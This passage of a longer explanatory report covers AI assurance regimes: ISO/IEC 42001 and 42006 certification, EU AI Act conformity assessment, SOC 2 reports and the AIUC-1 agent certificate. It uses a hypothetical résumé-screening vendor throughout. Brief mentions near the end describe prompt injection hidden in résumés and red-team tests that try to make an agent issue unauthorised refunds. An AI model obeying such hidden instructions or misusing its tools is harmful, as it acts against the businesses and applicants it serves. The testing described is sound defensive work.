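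People may also take a high assurance level to mean that a system is safe. The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope, exclusions, level and conclusion separately. But they also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. That is good for safety, but most published conclusions would then probably be favourable, and the public might treat "AAL-3" as a mark of quality.

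*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a developer could advertise an AAL-2 audit of its defences against hackers to parents worried about what its chatbot says to their children. The advertisement would be accurate, but the auditors would not have examined the risk that concerns the parents.

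## Certifying how an organisation manages AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006

The AI Assurance Levels are a proposal for a few frontier developers, whereas any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can already apply for certification of how it manages the technology. The criteria come from ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), an international standard usually called ISO/IEC 42001. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation pursues its aims for AI.

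ISO sells the standard, and the free sample stops partway through the clause on planning. People who have not bought it know the later requirements mainly from headings, definitions and summaries by certifiers and consultants.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Imagine a company with 120 employees that sells a résumé-screening tool. To meet the standard, it would need all the parts in this table.

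| Part | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Scope | Write down which activities the management system covers, such as designing and supporting the tool |
| Policy | Have top managers commit to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the system |
| Roles | Make someone responsible for conformity with the standard and for reports to top managers |
| Risk assessment | Decide which risks are acceptable, then judge the tool's risks by those criteria |
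| Impact assessment | Identify, evaluate and address the tool's effects on applicants and on society |
| Controls | Choose measures against the risks and justify the choice in writing |
| Internal audit | Check whether staff follow the procedures |
| Management review | Have top managers look at the results and decide what to change |
| Corrective action | Remove the cause of a fault so that it does not recur |

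The free sample contains the requirements for scope, policy, roles and risk criteria. The other rows follow its headings and definitions.

The risk assessment can include dangers to the company itself, such as a lawsuit, whereas the impact assessment is about other people.

A *control* is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a rule against releasing a new version before a bias test. According to a public summary by Mohandas, an annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The company does not have to adopt them all and can add its own. It records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, which must give a reason for including or excluding each control and reflect every risk the company has identified.

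ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the company decides what those criteria are. The standard also deliberately omits specific guidance on management processes, so the company can choose how to assess its risks, for example with failure modes and effects analysis.

ISO/IEC 42001 shares much of its structure and wording with ISO's other management standards, so a company already certified for information security can build on its existing management system. The shared text is probably also why an organisation seeking certification for its use of AI must determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

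### From application to stage 2

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), which applies to management systems of every kind. ISO sells this standard too, but accreditation bodies have made most of its rules public. India's NABCB, for example, reproduces them clause by clause in its checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

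In its application, the résumé-screening company describes the scope it wants, its sites and staff, any work it outsources and any consultant who helped it prepare. The certification body then decides whether it is competent to do the audit. If it accepts, it names the auditors early enough for the company to object to any of them.

Stage 1 mainly covers documents and readiness. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), slides from an American accreditation body, the auditors review the documented system and check whether the company understands the standard and is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. They also tell the company about weaknesses that could count as nonconformities in stage 2. The company gets time to fix these, and the certification body may postpone or cancel stage 2 if there are too many.

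In stage 2, the auditors examine whether the system works. They visit the company, read records, interview staff and watch them work. For example, they might pick a complaint from a rejected applicant and follow it through the company's files to see who dealt with it. They can do some of this remotely if the certification body has first analysed the risks.

The company knows the audit dates and plan in advance. Advance notice is reasonable when auditors are checking routines, because a company can't easily invent a year of consistent records in a fortnight. An announced audit offers less protection against deliberate concealment, and even an honest company will present itself favourably to auditors.

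### One nonconformity, from finding to closure

Suppose the auditors ask for records of the screening tool's last ten releases. The company's own procedure requires an impact assessment before each release, but three of the ten have none. One of those three changed how the tool scores gaps in employment.

If a company's procedures require an assessment for every release and it fails to do one, that is a nonconformity even if ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an assessment for every release, because the audit criteria include the company's own procedures. A company that had promised only one assessment a year might have passed on the same facts.

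The auditors classify the failure under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which defines a nonconformity as *major* if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results and *minor* if it does not. Several minor nonconformities with the same requirement can also add up to a major one. One missing assessment might be minor, but three in ten suggest that the procedure itself has broken down, so the auditors classify the failure as major.

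The auditors write down the requirement and the evidence, which in this case is the release dates and the missing records, and discuss both with the company. If the company argues that one release was too small to count and the auditors disagree, the lead auditor records the dispute. The auditors are not allowed to suggest a cause or a solution, because they would later have to judge their own advice.

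The company investigates and finds that engineers can publish a new version without anyone confirming that an assessment exists. It completes the three missing assessments, which corrects the immediate fault. It also changes its release software to block any version without a signed assessment, which addresses the cause.

The certification body then has to verify that both measures worked, perhaps by checking the next few releases. It has six months from the last day of stage 2. If stage 2 ended on 15 January and the body cannot verify this by 15 July, it must repeat stage 2 before it can recommend certification.

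One of the late assessments might show that the new scoring ranks women who took parental leave lower. The company would have to judge this by its own risk criteria. If it decided the difference was acceptable and recorded why, the auditors could close the nonconformity even though the tool had not changed.

If the auditors had classed the original finding as minor, the certification body could have granted the certificate after accepting a plan to fix the problem. A company can therefore hold a valid certificate while some minor faults remain unfixed. Buyers may never learn of them, because the audit report is confidential unless the company chooses to share it. By contrast, customers who receive a SOC 2 report, a common form of assurance for cloud services, get a description of the auditor's tests.

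### Decision, surveillance and renewal

Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. This person can overrule an auditor who has become too friendly with the company. But they work mostly from the audit team's report, so they would not know about a problem the team missed.

The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once in each calendar year except the renewal year, and the first visit must be within 12 months of the certification decision. These *surveillance* visits do not have to cover the whole system, but auditors do look at internal audits, complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and how the company advertises its certificate. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* puts the length of a surveillance audit at a third of the initial audit's.

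In the third year, the auditors examine the whole system again, and the company has to resolve any major nonconformity before the certificate expires. The certification body can make short-notice visits to investigate complaints. It must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses an audit. If the company does not resolve the problem in time, the body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

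Between visits, the company must report changes that may affect its management system, such as a new owner or a major change of procedure. It would not necessarily have to report retraining the screening tool. The auditors rely on the company to assess each new version of the tool under its own procedures, and they review a sample of those assessments at their next visit.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

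The general rules were not written for AI, and certifiers had no published international standard on how to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 for the first 19 months after it appeared. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, provided one in July 2025. Its free sample covers competence and impartiality in full, and NABCB's checklist reproduces most of the rest.

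Each auditor needs a university degree or equivalent education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need recent experience auditing management systems and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must understand impact assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

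These are fairly modest requirements. Someone with a year's experience with AI should be able to notice that a bias test is missing, but perhaps not that a vendor ran the test on the wrong data. Because few people have audited AI management systems, lead auditors can also count three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits until the end of 2027.

An annex sets the minimum time for an audit. It is not in the free sample, so the method is publicly known mainly from certifiers' descriptions. NSAI, Ireland's standards authority, bases the starting time on the number of employees involved in developing or using AI, then adjusts it by percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. If the starting time for the résumé-screening company were eight days and the adjustments added 25%, the audit would take ten days.

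The Cloud Security Alliance puts surveillance audits at two to five days or more, which implies roughly six to fifteen days or more for the initial audit. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to spend much longer, weeks or months, on a single frontier system even at their lowest level. Headcount is also an imperfect guide to risk, since ten people can run a tool that rejects a million applicants. The adjustments for sensitive uses should help, but a company still has some incentive to keep its headcount down. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* advises including everyone whose role directly or indirectly influences the management system, but people could disagree about whether that includes, say, a salesperson who helps customers choose settings.

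The third addition concerns impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already states that payment by the client is a potential threat to impartiality. Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers may not advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit to another firm. They may teach public courses if they provide only generic information. These rules stop certifiers from certifying their own advice, but clients still choose and pay their certifiers.

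The standard also requires the certification body to ask, before the audit, whether the company will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the body concludes that it can't audit the company adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the company grants access. This gives certifiers some leverage, although a certifier that wants the company's business may decide that it doesn't need the withheld material.

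### Accreditation and uptake in 2025 and 2026

Anyone can sell a certificate with "ISO/IEC 42001" on it, so accreditation matters to buyers. To accredit a certifier, an accreditation body examines its procedures and staff and watches some of its audits. On NABCB's checklist, the certifier names the document that meets each clause, and an assessor answers "yes" or "no" and comments. ANAB, the main American accreditation body, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its accreditation requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*.

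Accreditation bodies also have to recognise one another for certificates to be useful abroad. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, certificates carry more weight internationally if the certifier's accreditation comes from a recognised member of the Global Accreditation Cooperation.

*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada ran a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. The council then accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. Jose Costa of MHM warned buyers about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, because nobody independent has checked those firms' competence or impartiality. His point is sound, although he has a commercial reason to discourage buyers from using these rivals.

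Larger certifiers followed once the final rules were out. ANAB had accredited the German group DEKRA by November 2025, according to DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025). DQS (2026) announced its ANAB accreditation in February. In March, BSI (2026) added ANAB to its British and Dutch accreditations and described itself as the first certifier to hold all three.

These announcements show that accredited certificates are becoming easier to buy, but not how many organisations have bought one. BSI reports rapidly growing demand, though it sells both certification and the British edition of the standards. Certificates are hard to count because certifiers do not have to publish a list and only have to confirm a particular client's status when asked. A buyer considering a specific vendor can still ask the certifier whether the vendor's certificate is valid and what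 it covers.

### What the certificate means

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that a management system meets the standard, can consistently achieve the organisation's own policy and objectives, and works in practice. Because auditors look only at samples, certification is "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity". The résumé-screening company's certificate would be decent evidence that the company assesses new versions of its tool and follows up complaints, but it would not establish that the tool picks good candidates or treats men and women alike.

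The certificate applies only within its stated scope, so it would not cover a video-interview product that the company later bought and left out of that scope. Certifiers are supposed to prevent abuse by making sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer can ask the company for that document and see which controls the company left out.

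Auditors consider whether the management system can keep the company within the law, but a certification audit is "not a legal compliance audit". They might check that someone follows changes in employment law, but they would not rule on whether the tool discriminates illegally. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in March 2026, but a certificate does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for individual high-risk systems.

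Certified companies are not allowed to put the certification mark on a product, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise them to label products or services. Modulos, an AI governance company, complains that organisations still confuse certifying a management system with certifying a product, and then spend months preparing for a certificate that doesn't give them what they expected.

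### The case for certifying process, and against it

The best argument for certifying a management system is that a certificate for an AI product soon goes out of date. If the company retrains its screening tool every month, a buyer needs to know that someone will test the next version too. Sartoretto similarly argues that the management approach supports consistent outcomes over time because it covers roles, risk controls and improvement for all the AI an organisation builds, buys or uses.

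An audit of how an organisation manages AI can also find problems that a test of one product would miss. The Canadian pilot showed why companies need to keep an inventory of their AI systems, know where their data came from and manage the risks of models they buy from others. For example, a bank with 60 AI systems may benefit more from learning that nobody is responsible for 15 of them than from a thorough audit of its best-known chatbot.

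The main objection is that a company can follow a good procedure and still sell a bad product. One vendor might refuse to release a screening tool with an impact ratio below 0.9 while another accepts 0.6, and both could get a certificate if they set their limits properly, document them and follow them. A buyer who saw only the certificates could not tell which vendor had the stricter limit.

Auditors also check whether the management system achieves its objectives, so the certificate covers more than paperwork. But the company sets those objectives, so the second vendor's system would be working as intended when it released a tool with a ratio of 0.65.

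ISO/IEC 42001 could hardly set a limit itself, because it has to suit hiring software, medical scanners and a shop's chatbot. The Standards Council of Canada concluded from its pilot that the standard is "intentionally general", and that certifiers should combine it with sector-specific schemes in riskier settings. Such schemes would add testable criteria and sampling rules, as existing ones do for food safety and timber tracing. Auditors would have less room to interpret the same requirement differently.

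ISO/IEC 42006 allows for combining management-system certification with product certification. A certifier of AI products can use a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of the evidence, instead of checking the same procedures again, and then test the product itself. For hiring tools, a scheme could specify a minimum impact ratio, the number of applicants in the test and which changes require a new test. The difficult part would be agreeing on the minimum ratio, which New York City's Local Law 144 does not set.

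## Assessing an AI system under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates hiring tools as well as the companies behind them, though it doesn't set a minimum impact ratio for such tools either. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI component that keeps a lift safe. Before a *provider* (usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) can put a high-risk system on the market, someone has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security.

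Many providers will assess their own systems. Others need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under EU law.

### The new dates

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

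| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

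Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities.

A system that is already on the market when the Act's requirements for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. One sale before then is enough to qualify, so if the résumé-screening company from the previous section sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without an assessment. This gives the company a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including improvements.

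### Which systems take which route

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the routes for the uses in Annex III, and the Omnibus rewrote the rules for products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition (Annex III, point 1) | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, in which case it may assess itself |
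| The other seven areas in Annex III, including hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and (since July) machinery, in Section B of Annex I | Nobody under the AI Act; the EU is to write similar requirements into the product laws |

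A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though Annex III lists its use, for example because the system performs a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. A tool that ranks candidates would have trouble qualifying for this exemption. As in New York, the company makes the first judgement about whether the law covers it, but an EU provider has to document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation.

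AI in an Annex I product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) at Germany's national accreditation body applied this rule product by product. They found that most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in the riskier device classes. Custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient can therefore be exempt from all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

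Jacobs and colleagues also objected that some product procedures examine the product but not the organisation that makes it, even though an AI system can change after sale. The Commission's draft Omnibus added a check of the organisation but dropped the guaranteed check of the AI system's documentation. The final text requires both checks and later surveillance.

### Self-assessment, step by step

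The Act's name for self-assessment is *internal control*. Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, contains the first three of these steps, and other articles of the Act add the rest:

1. The provider checks that its *quality management system*, the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its AI, meets the Act's requirements.
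2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies.
3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs an *EU declaration of conformity*, which it keeps for the authorities.
5. It adds the *CE marking*, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. For software, the mark can be digital.
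6. If the use is on the Annex III list, it registers itself and the system in an EU database. (Critical infrastructure goes in national registers instead.)

In conformity assessment terms, the result is a declaration rather than a certification, so an employer who sees a CE mark on a hiring tool is relying on the vendor's word. If the résumé-screening company skipped its bias tests for three of its last ten releases, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who sampled the release records might notice. Under internal control, nobody outside the company has to look at those records before the tool goes on sale.

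The vendor does take a legal risk by giving it, because authorities can investigate the system later. Jacobs and colleagues also point out that a CE mark does not protect a company from product liability claims.

### What a notified body may demand

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for notified bodies. A provider of face-recognition software, for example, picks one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another. If the software is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead.

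The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence as it goes:

- Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the data that the provider used to train and test the system.
- It can make the provider supply further evidence or run further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run its own.
- It can get access to the model itself, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it has to give reasons.

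Casper and colleagues wanted rigorous audits to start from access to a model's internals, but the Act makes such access a last resort. This order seems sensible for assessing bias, because test data usually reveal more about differences between groups than a model's parameters do, but it is less suited to finding hidden behaviour. A provider that wants to protect its model can also argue that the notified body has not yet tried everything else.

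If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which may have conditions. If not, the notified body must explain its refusal in detail. A provider whose training data fall short must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, and the provider must give it access to the premises where staff develop and test the system. The notified body may also retest the system.

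The Omnibus changed who chooses the assessor in a few cases. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment, the provider still pays for it but applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment. This will mainly affect biometric systems, because most systems that need a notified body are products outside this arrangement.

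### How a body is designated

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to its country's notifying authority and must show, preferably through accreditation, that it is competent, independent and impartial. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Europe's accreditation bodies recommend ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for work under Annex VII, because the assessor has to judge a product's documentation as well as a management system. A firm accredited only for ISO/IEC 42001 audits would therefore need to provide more evidence.

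Each designation covers particular kinds of AI, which the Omnibus lists by code. To assess software that infers emotions from video, an organisation would need the codes for emotion recognition and for machine learning on images and video. Other codes cover generative AI and emerging technologies, including AI agents.

The current number of designated bodies is uncertain, and lawmakers gave no count when they amended the Act, but designation started late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported concerns that delays could hold up medical devices that use AI.

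The Omnibus should make assessors available sooner. Where product law provides for it, an organisation can apply for designation under that law and the AI Act together. Notified bodies for medical devices, lifts and similar products may also assess the AI in those products before being designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked the bodies' independence and competence. The preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, but the binding text only sets a deadline of 28 January 2028 for applying for designation. If the 18-month limit applies, the power would end six months before the duties for these products begin.

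### When a change triggers a new assessment

A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This applies even if the provider does not plan to sell the modified system to anyone else.

Suppose the résumé-screening company retrains its tool every month. If its original documentation describes the retraining and the expected changes in performance, the monthly updates do not count as substantial modifications. If the company then adds a feature that scores video interviews, the tool will probably need a new assessment.

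A provider using internal control decides for itself whether it has made a substantial modification. Under Annex VII, it must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to reassess the system or add a supplement to the certificate. This difference could matter more than the initial assessment for a product that changes often, because a provider judging its own update just before release has an incentive to call it minor.

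The distinction is especially hard to apply to AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with other software. An agent that screens applicants might learn from recruiters' feedback and gradually rank people differently, without a new release to assess. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts.

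### Harmonised standards and the missing criteria

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which gives an assessor little to measure. *Harmonised standards*, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but a biometrics provider that does so normally needs a notified body to assess its system.

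Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Nannini and colleagues described its progress in April 2026:

| Draft | Subject | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management system | Public enquiry completed in January |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Working draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft |
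| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Working draft |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | Working draft |

CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. To save time, they decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a favourable vote in the public enquiry. Even after the standards are published, providers get no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites them.

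Following prEN 18286, the most advanced draft standard, would not be enough to let a biometrics provider assess itself without a notified body. The draft covers the provider's quality management system, but the choice of assessment route depends on standards for the AI system, such as those on accuracy and data.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives and risk limits, whereas the AI Act requires the company to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard also lacks technical specifications for individual systems, so a certified company still has to show that each high-risk product complies with the Act.

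### A trial self-certification

While the standards were still in preparation, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, as a substitute. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire about six aspects of an AI system: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They applied it to the software behind RIOT, an art installation whose film changes according to the emotion detected on a visitor's face through a webcam. They had time to assess only reliability and fairness.

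The original software was no longer in development, so the researchers rebuilt it. Their version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. Technical tests then showed that the model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, which the documented accuracy had hidden. Assigning equal probability to all four emotions would give 25%. The researchers could not check for bias because the images had no information about people's sex, race or age.

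They built a larger model, added more images and used another program to label the faces by demographic group. The new model was right 68% of the time, above the target of 60%, and its confidence rose to 79%.

| Group | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| White people | Nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| Black people | 62% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.6% |

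Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system now met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. The exercise was useful because it exposed real faults, some of which the researchers then fixed. It also suggests that a provider under internal control should not rely on its existing documents, which may omit the measurement that would reveal a fault.

The improvement in reliability is less certain than it appears. The researchers tested the two models on different sets of images, so some of the 14-point gain in accuracy may come from easier pictures. Higher confidence is also not necessarily better. The old model was right twice as often as its confidence implied. If the 79% confidence is an average over all answers, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time.

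The verdict on fairness depended even more on the researchers' own judgement. They considered a gap of almost eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable, but did not derive this limit from a law or standard. They also accepted the poor result for people aged 70 or over because they could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience, though they acknowledged that other uses would require a fix. An outside assessor might well have refused to pass the system, since people over 70 also go to art exhibitions.

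The trial could not establish that the system complies with the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the researchers left out four of its six dimensions. They also did not carry out the Act's formal procedure. Because emotion recognition is a biometric use, self-assessment would not be enough without harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, and the system's provider would need a notified body.

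### Should providers assess themselves?

A company that has spent two years on a hiring tool has an interest in finding that the tool complies, since a strict assessment could delay the launch. A lenient assessment hurts the company only if someone finds out, and rejected applicants are unlikely to, because they rarely see how the tool scored anyone else.

Internal control requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, whereas a notified body carries out repeated inspections. Jacobs and colleagues also argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. They work for an accreditation body and so have a professional interest in third-party assessment, but their argument is sound. A hiring tool that treated men and women alike at launch may stop doing so after a year of feedback from recruiters.

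The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. Suppose the EU had 30 notified bodies that could each assess 20 systems a year. They would need ten years to assess 6,000 high-risk systems, and many products would be obsolete before anyone examined them. The fees and delays would also burden small companies more than large ones. The Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies have to accept, but an assessor still needs time to examine the system.

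Using a notified body would not remove the conflict of interest, because the provider normally chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors with such contracts. But a notified body has other clients and can lose its designation, so it depends less on the success of any one product than the provider does.

The Act lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other areas where providers now assess themselves. One compromise would be to start with the periodic audits and let companies launch their products without waiting for outside approval. This would address the lack of later checks and cost less than a full assessment.

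Before it makes the audits compulsory, the Commission has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A lack of capacity could delay reform for a long time. The current list of codes has none for hiring tools, so no organisation can obtain a designation to assess them specifically as hiring tools, and a certification firm has little reason to hire specialists for work that the law does not yet require. The Commission can add a code itself, and would probably have to do so well before the audits became compulsory.

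## Assurance reports and private certificates for AI products

Neither a CE mark nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows the evidence behind it, so a buyer who wants to see that evidence can ask for an *attestation report*. In it, the vendor's managers state that their controls meet certain criteria, and an accountant tests that statement and signs an opinion on it.

SOC 2 is the most familiar attestation report for software. Accountants produce it under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's main body in the United States. Accountants elsewhere do similar work under ISAE 3000. A SOC 2 examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as Umesh explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026). Security is required, and the company chooses which of the others to include.

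### Type 1 and Type 2

In a *Type 1* report, the accountant judges whether the company had suitably designed controls on a particular date. In a *Type 2* report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test with its result.

Suppose the résumé-screening company that skipped the impact assessment for three of its ten releases had listed the assessment as one of its controls. In a Type 1 examination, the accountant would have found a sensible procedure and no fault. In a Type 2 examination that checked all ten releases, the accountant would have reported three *exceptions*, and a buyer could have asked about each one. The report would list them even if the accountant decided that they were not serious enough to qualify the opinion.

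Accountants usually check a sample, so they can miss rare failures. If a company made 400 software changes in a year and skipped a required test for 40 of them, a random sample of 25 would miss all 40 about 7% of the time. If it skipped the test for only eight changes, the sample would miss them all about 60% of the time.

The period a Type 2 report covers also ends on a fixed date. If the period ended in June and a buyer reads the report in December, the accountant has not looked at the past six months. Vendors often cover those months with a *bridge letter* stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant does not check the letter.

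### What SOC 2 misses

SOC 2 is useful for finding out whether a vendor protects applicants' data, but much less useful for finding out whether its AI works well. SOC 2's processing integrity criteria cover whether a system processes information completely, accurately and on time, judged by the company's own objectives, so a tool could process every résumé as designed and still rank women lower.

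Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to AI agents. One such risk is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a résumé or other material it reads.

The AICPA proposed an update to SOC 2 in October 2026. According to Umesh, the draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data and automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. Points of focus are considerations for the company and its accountant rather than separate requirements, so the update would not require every AI vendor to test for bias. In November, the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA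 Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). A vague description can leave a buyer unsure whether the examination covered the AI features.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, wrote AIUC-1 to deal with these risks. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, to build an insurance, audit and certification business for AI agents.

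The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC sent the text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, with its *Response to Consultation*. The response illustrates the method with a hypothetical agent that can issue refunds. The vendor restricts the agent to approved tools, caps its transactions and logs every action. An auditor checks the evidence for these controls, and a tester then tries to make the agent issue an unauthorised refund or open restricted data.

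Schellman, an American audit firm, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). BSI and Sensiba also offer audits. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's controls over a system | The company's management of AI | A particular AI agent and its controls |
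| Who checks | An accountant | A certification body | An auditor checks controls and AIUC tests the agent |
| Who sets rules for the checker | AICPA | ISO/IEC, with accreditation bodies checking compliance | AIUC |
| What the buyer can see | Opinion, tests and exceptions | Certificate; the audit report only if the vendor shares it | Certificate, plus test evidence on request |
| How often | Usually every year | Yearly visits and renewal after three years | Yearly audit and tests every three months |

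The quarterly tests cover attacks on the agent, harmful or out-of-scope answers, invented facts, misuse of tools and any other risks the vendor has identified. They improve on a yearly check because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. But the requirements don't set a limit on how many tests an agent can fail. AIUC may apply a limit when it decides on the certificate, so a buyer should ask what the limit was and how close the agent came to it.

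AIUC-1 would also be a weak substitute for a bias audit of a hiring tool. It includes bias among the harmful outputs that testers look for, and it calls for vendors to filter out biased statements. But it lists monitoring for discriminatory patterns as something vendors "may" do, not something they "should" do. A hiring tool can reject women at a higher rate than men without producing a biased statement, and only a comparison of outcomes would reveal the disparity.

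AIUC itself tells banks that a provider's certificate does not show that an agent is properly configured and controlled where they use it. The same limit applies to an employer that buys a hiring agent and then changes its settings.

### The link to insurance

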